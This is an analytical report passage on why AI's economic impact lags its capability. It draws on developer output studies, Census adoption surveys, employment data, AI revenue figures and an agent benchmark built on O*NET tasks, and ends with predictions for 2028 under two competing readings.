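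Computing power is another limit. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on the main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. At the April rate, AI for the 57 million US jobs that people can do from home would cost nearly $600 billion a year. Most jobs need less computing than programming does, and prices may fall. But FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that costs are already constraining AI use at several companies in a McKinsey survey.

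Physical tasks add a delay because someone has to build machines to do them. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* cites a McKinsey survey in which 12% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up AI agents in IT and 3% said so for manufacturing. Agriculture, transportation and construction also lag in AI use, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Manufacturers apparently use AI more in the office than on the production line. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services"; it then began asking about any business function. Figures in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) imply that the share of manufacturers answering yes rose from about 5% to 12% after the change.

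A better model can shorten some of these delays within months, since AI that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking. But it can't change a licensing law, and factories still have to make the chips and robots. So the delay will probably keep varying between industries even if AI improves at everything.

### More code, but not much more software

Software developers adopted AI early, and they leave detailed records of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

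| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The gain is 180% when measured in commits but 30% when measured in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the people who still review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, which makes *ρ* equal to −3 in the formula that Epoch AI used for remote and in-person work. If AI's output and human effort had equal weight and AI's output became unlimited, total output would rise by a factor of about 1.26 (2^(1/3)). With an elasticity of 0.5, it would double.

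The gains shrink again when the software reaches its users. Demirer and colleagues looked at the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and SourceForge, another site for downloading software. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Downloads and user reviews showed no corresponding rise either, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the work. A growing share of new apps did not reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use, which could be where much of the benefit is.

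The company that wanted to double its output essentially reached that target in ten months. Its developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers who studied it attribute only part of the increase to AI. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase, after allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company in the same month. Stricter methods gave smaller gains that were not clearly distinguishable from zero.

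Engineers can inflate a target like this by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but these engineers don't seem to have done so, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues did not measure what the added code was worth. In the table above, a 2.5-fold increase in pull requests went with a 1.3-fold increase in releases, so a doubling of pull requests is weak evidence that the company delivered twice as much to its customers.

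### Wide adoption, shallow use

How many firms use AI depends on whom one asks. Allen compared three US surveys from late 2025.

| What the survey counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Workers who used it for work every day in the previous week | 12% |
| Share of the workforce employed by firms that use AI | 78% |

The first and last figures differ mostly because of firm size. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI the most. If a bank with 10,000 employees adopts AI for one team, all 10,000 count towards the 78%. The figure for daily use is probably the most relevant to output.

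The Census Bureau's series is the best record of change over time, but any increase caused by its switch to a broader question should not be counted as growth in AI use. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used AI in the previous two weeks, and by late 2025 about 10% did, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Under the broader question, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. At that pace, half of US firms would be using AI around the end of 2029. Use is higher among the largest firms, where it rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October, according to calculations in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

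The Census Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026 because an executive order had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The survey now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence", with a note about the former name. In the first results, the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, and the share who did not know rose from 9.6% to 13.9% (IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*). The new name may have confused respondents, though nobody has established that. The small fall is not a reliable sign that adoption has peaked.

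*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks rather than to take tasks over. One would expect such limited use to affect output slowly, however capable AI is.

Deeper use of AI has not clearly raised profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of McKinsey's survey respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Across the survey, the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. This share doesn't measure whether the effect grew at organisations that already had one, and agents introduced in the past year may not have raised earnings yet. But if agents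 are as useful as their test scores suggest, the share reporting an effect should start rising soon.

Firms' plans to adopt AI are a useful early sign of adoption, but not of its effects. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper which found that in late 2025 just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. The reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

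### Employment and the test of exposure scores

Most employers report that AI has not changed how many people they employ. Tabarrok compares two rounds of a Census question about whether AI had changed a business's employment in the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% of businesses said AI had increased their employment, 2.6% said it had reduced it and 94.6% saw no change. Two years later the figures were 2.3%, 2.0% and 95.7%, even though far more firms were using AI.

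These answers could miss an early effect, because a firm that doesn't replace someone who leaves may not think of this as AI reducing its employment. In a survey of small businesses, firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off (PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*). Skipped hires would first hurt people entering the job market.

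Economists at Stanford have found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers in their early twenties has fallen behind that of their peers. AI may be doing the work that firms used to give to beginners. But remote work could also explain the pattern, because exposed jobs are mostly done on computers and many can be done from home. Beginners learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, so employers may have hired fewer of them. Comparing jobs that are equally easy to do remotely but differ in exposure to AI would help separate the two explanations. If young workers' employment fell behind only in the more exposed jobs, remote work could not be the whole cause.

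The same comparison would test exposure scores, which are useful as forecasts only if occupations with high scores later change more than others. Researchers would have to use scores from before the change, since raters who know which jobs are shrinking might score them higher. They would need to look at wages and hiring as well as total employment, because AI could make an exposed occupation more productive and increase demand for it.

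Task-based scores may not predict job losses well. The Census Bureau working paper found that firms were more likely to report AI-related job cuts if they used AI in more business functions or invested more in their operations for it. Once it allowed for these factors, it found no significant link between workers' use of AI in their tasks and job cuts. These findings are correlational and concern actual use of AI, not exposure to it. But they suggest that two occupations with the same score could fare very differently if the employers of only one reorganised around AI.

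### Revenue arrives before the benefits

AI revenue has grown much faster than productivity, which showed no break in its trend as of July 2026. Revenue can serve as a forecasting anchor, but it measures what customers pay rather than what they gain. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on the main coding tool rose about 20-fold in nine months while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold, so spending on the tool per pull request rose more than tenfold. The tool may still have been a bargain, since $856 a month is little compared with an engineer's salary. But a forecaster who used the rise in revenue to measure impact would have greatly overestimated it.

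The reliability of the figures also varies. Nvidia's $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026 is unaudited, like most quarterly results, but auditors check the company's annual accounts. Figures for private AI developers are often unaudited "run rates", a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company whose monthly revenue rises steadily from $1 billion in January to $4 billion in December earns $30 billion that year but can announce a run rate of $48 billion. Run rates from unnamed sources deserve even less weight.

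### Comparing what agents can do with what people use them for

A direct measure of the delay would compare capability and use for the same tasks. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) attempted this for nine occupations. To measure use, they matched about 790,000 work-related conversations with ChatGPT to tasks in O*NET. To measure capability, they gave an AI agent nearly 5,000 invented office requests based on O*NET tasks. In one, a human resources specialist asks the agent to find an employee, check her leave, write a short programming quiz and schedule the exam.

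The agent, running on Kimi-k2.5, made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. It did better at the sequence of steps, averaging 4.08 out of 5, so it usually chose the right steps but often got the details wrong. Help from a simulated user improved the sequence but made the details worse.

Somerstep and colleagues conclude that capability is ahead of use. For each occupation, they compare the share of requests on which the agent's sequence of steps was perfect with the share whose tasks appeared at least four times in the conversations. They also find that only 0.4% of all occupations use AI for at least three-quarters of their tasks, compared with about 4% in an earlier Anthropic study.

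The comparison can't show how long the delay is. A perfect sequence of steps can still include wrong details, which makes the agent look more capable than an employer would find it. The measure of use depends on the size of the collection, since a larger one would push more tasks past four conversations. The conversations also come from older versions of ChatGPT, so they probably understate current use. Kimi-k2.5 wrote the requests and simulated both the user and the office software, so real offices may be harder. The method would be much more informative with recent conversations, real software and several models.

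### Two readings of the delay

This evidence may mean that capability tests overstate how useful AI is. Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues that benchmark designers favor tasks that are clean and quick to score. GPT-5.2 reached parity with experts on GDPval while AI's economic effects remained muted. Ho also notes that time horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures, which could reduce a five-hour horizon to three minutes. If the tests do overstate usefulness, there is little delayed impact to wait for, because AI can't yet do much of the work that the tests are supposed to represent.

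Alternatively, most of the economic impact may still be to come. Most firms use AI for only a few things, and coding agents have been widespread for little more than a year. At the company studied by He et al., the gains grew with months of use and were largest in newer code, which is consistent with a delay caused by learning and reorganisation. If so, economic figures should improve even if AI models stop getting better.

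Test scores could keep rising under either reading, so more test results won't show which is right. The table shows what each reading predicts by late 2028. The thresholds are rough judgments and assume no recession or other large shock.

| Figure | Latest value | If tests overstate usefulness | If impact is on its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases per developer using AI | 1.3x | Below 1.5x, even if commits keep rising | 2x or more |
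| Total use of new apps | No increase | Little or no increase | Clear increase |
| Organisations reporting an effect on earnings | 37% | About 40% or less | Over 50% |
| US productivity growth | About 1.9% (2025) | Close to 2% | 2.5% or more for two years |

For software, the evidence fits a mixture of the two. AI clearly helps people write code, so the tests measure something useful, but releases have risen only slightly, which shows that the tests cover only part of the job. Whether the rest catches up depends on whether AI or reorganised teams can reduce the load on the people who review and release code. For most other work, firms have used AI too little for the flat economic figures to be strong evidence against it.

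Better models could also improve every figure in the table, which would make it look as though firms had just needed time. He and colleagues could not separate the effect of experience from the effect of new models. When they tested an invented release date in August 2025, it seemed to raise output as much as the real ones.

Comparing firms that adopted AI at different times would help show whether gains lag because firms need time to reorganise. In late 2028, firms that started using agents in 2025 and firms that started in 2027 will be able to use the same models. If the earlier adopters have gained much more, relative to similar firms and to their own past results, then time to reorganise matters and the later adopters should eventually see similar gains. If both groups have gained equally little, more time is unlikely to help.
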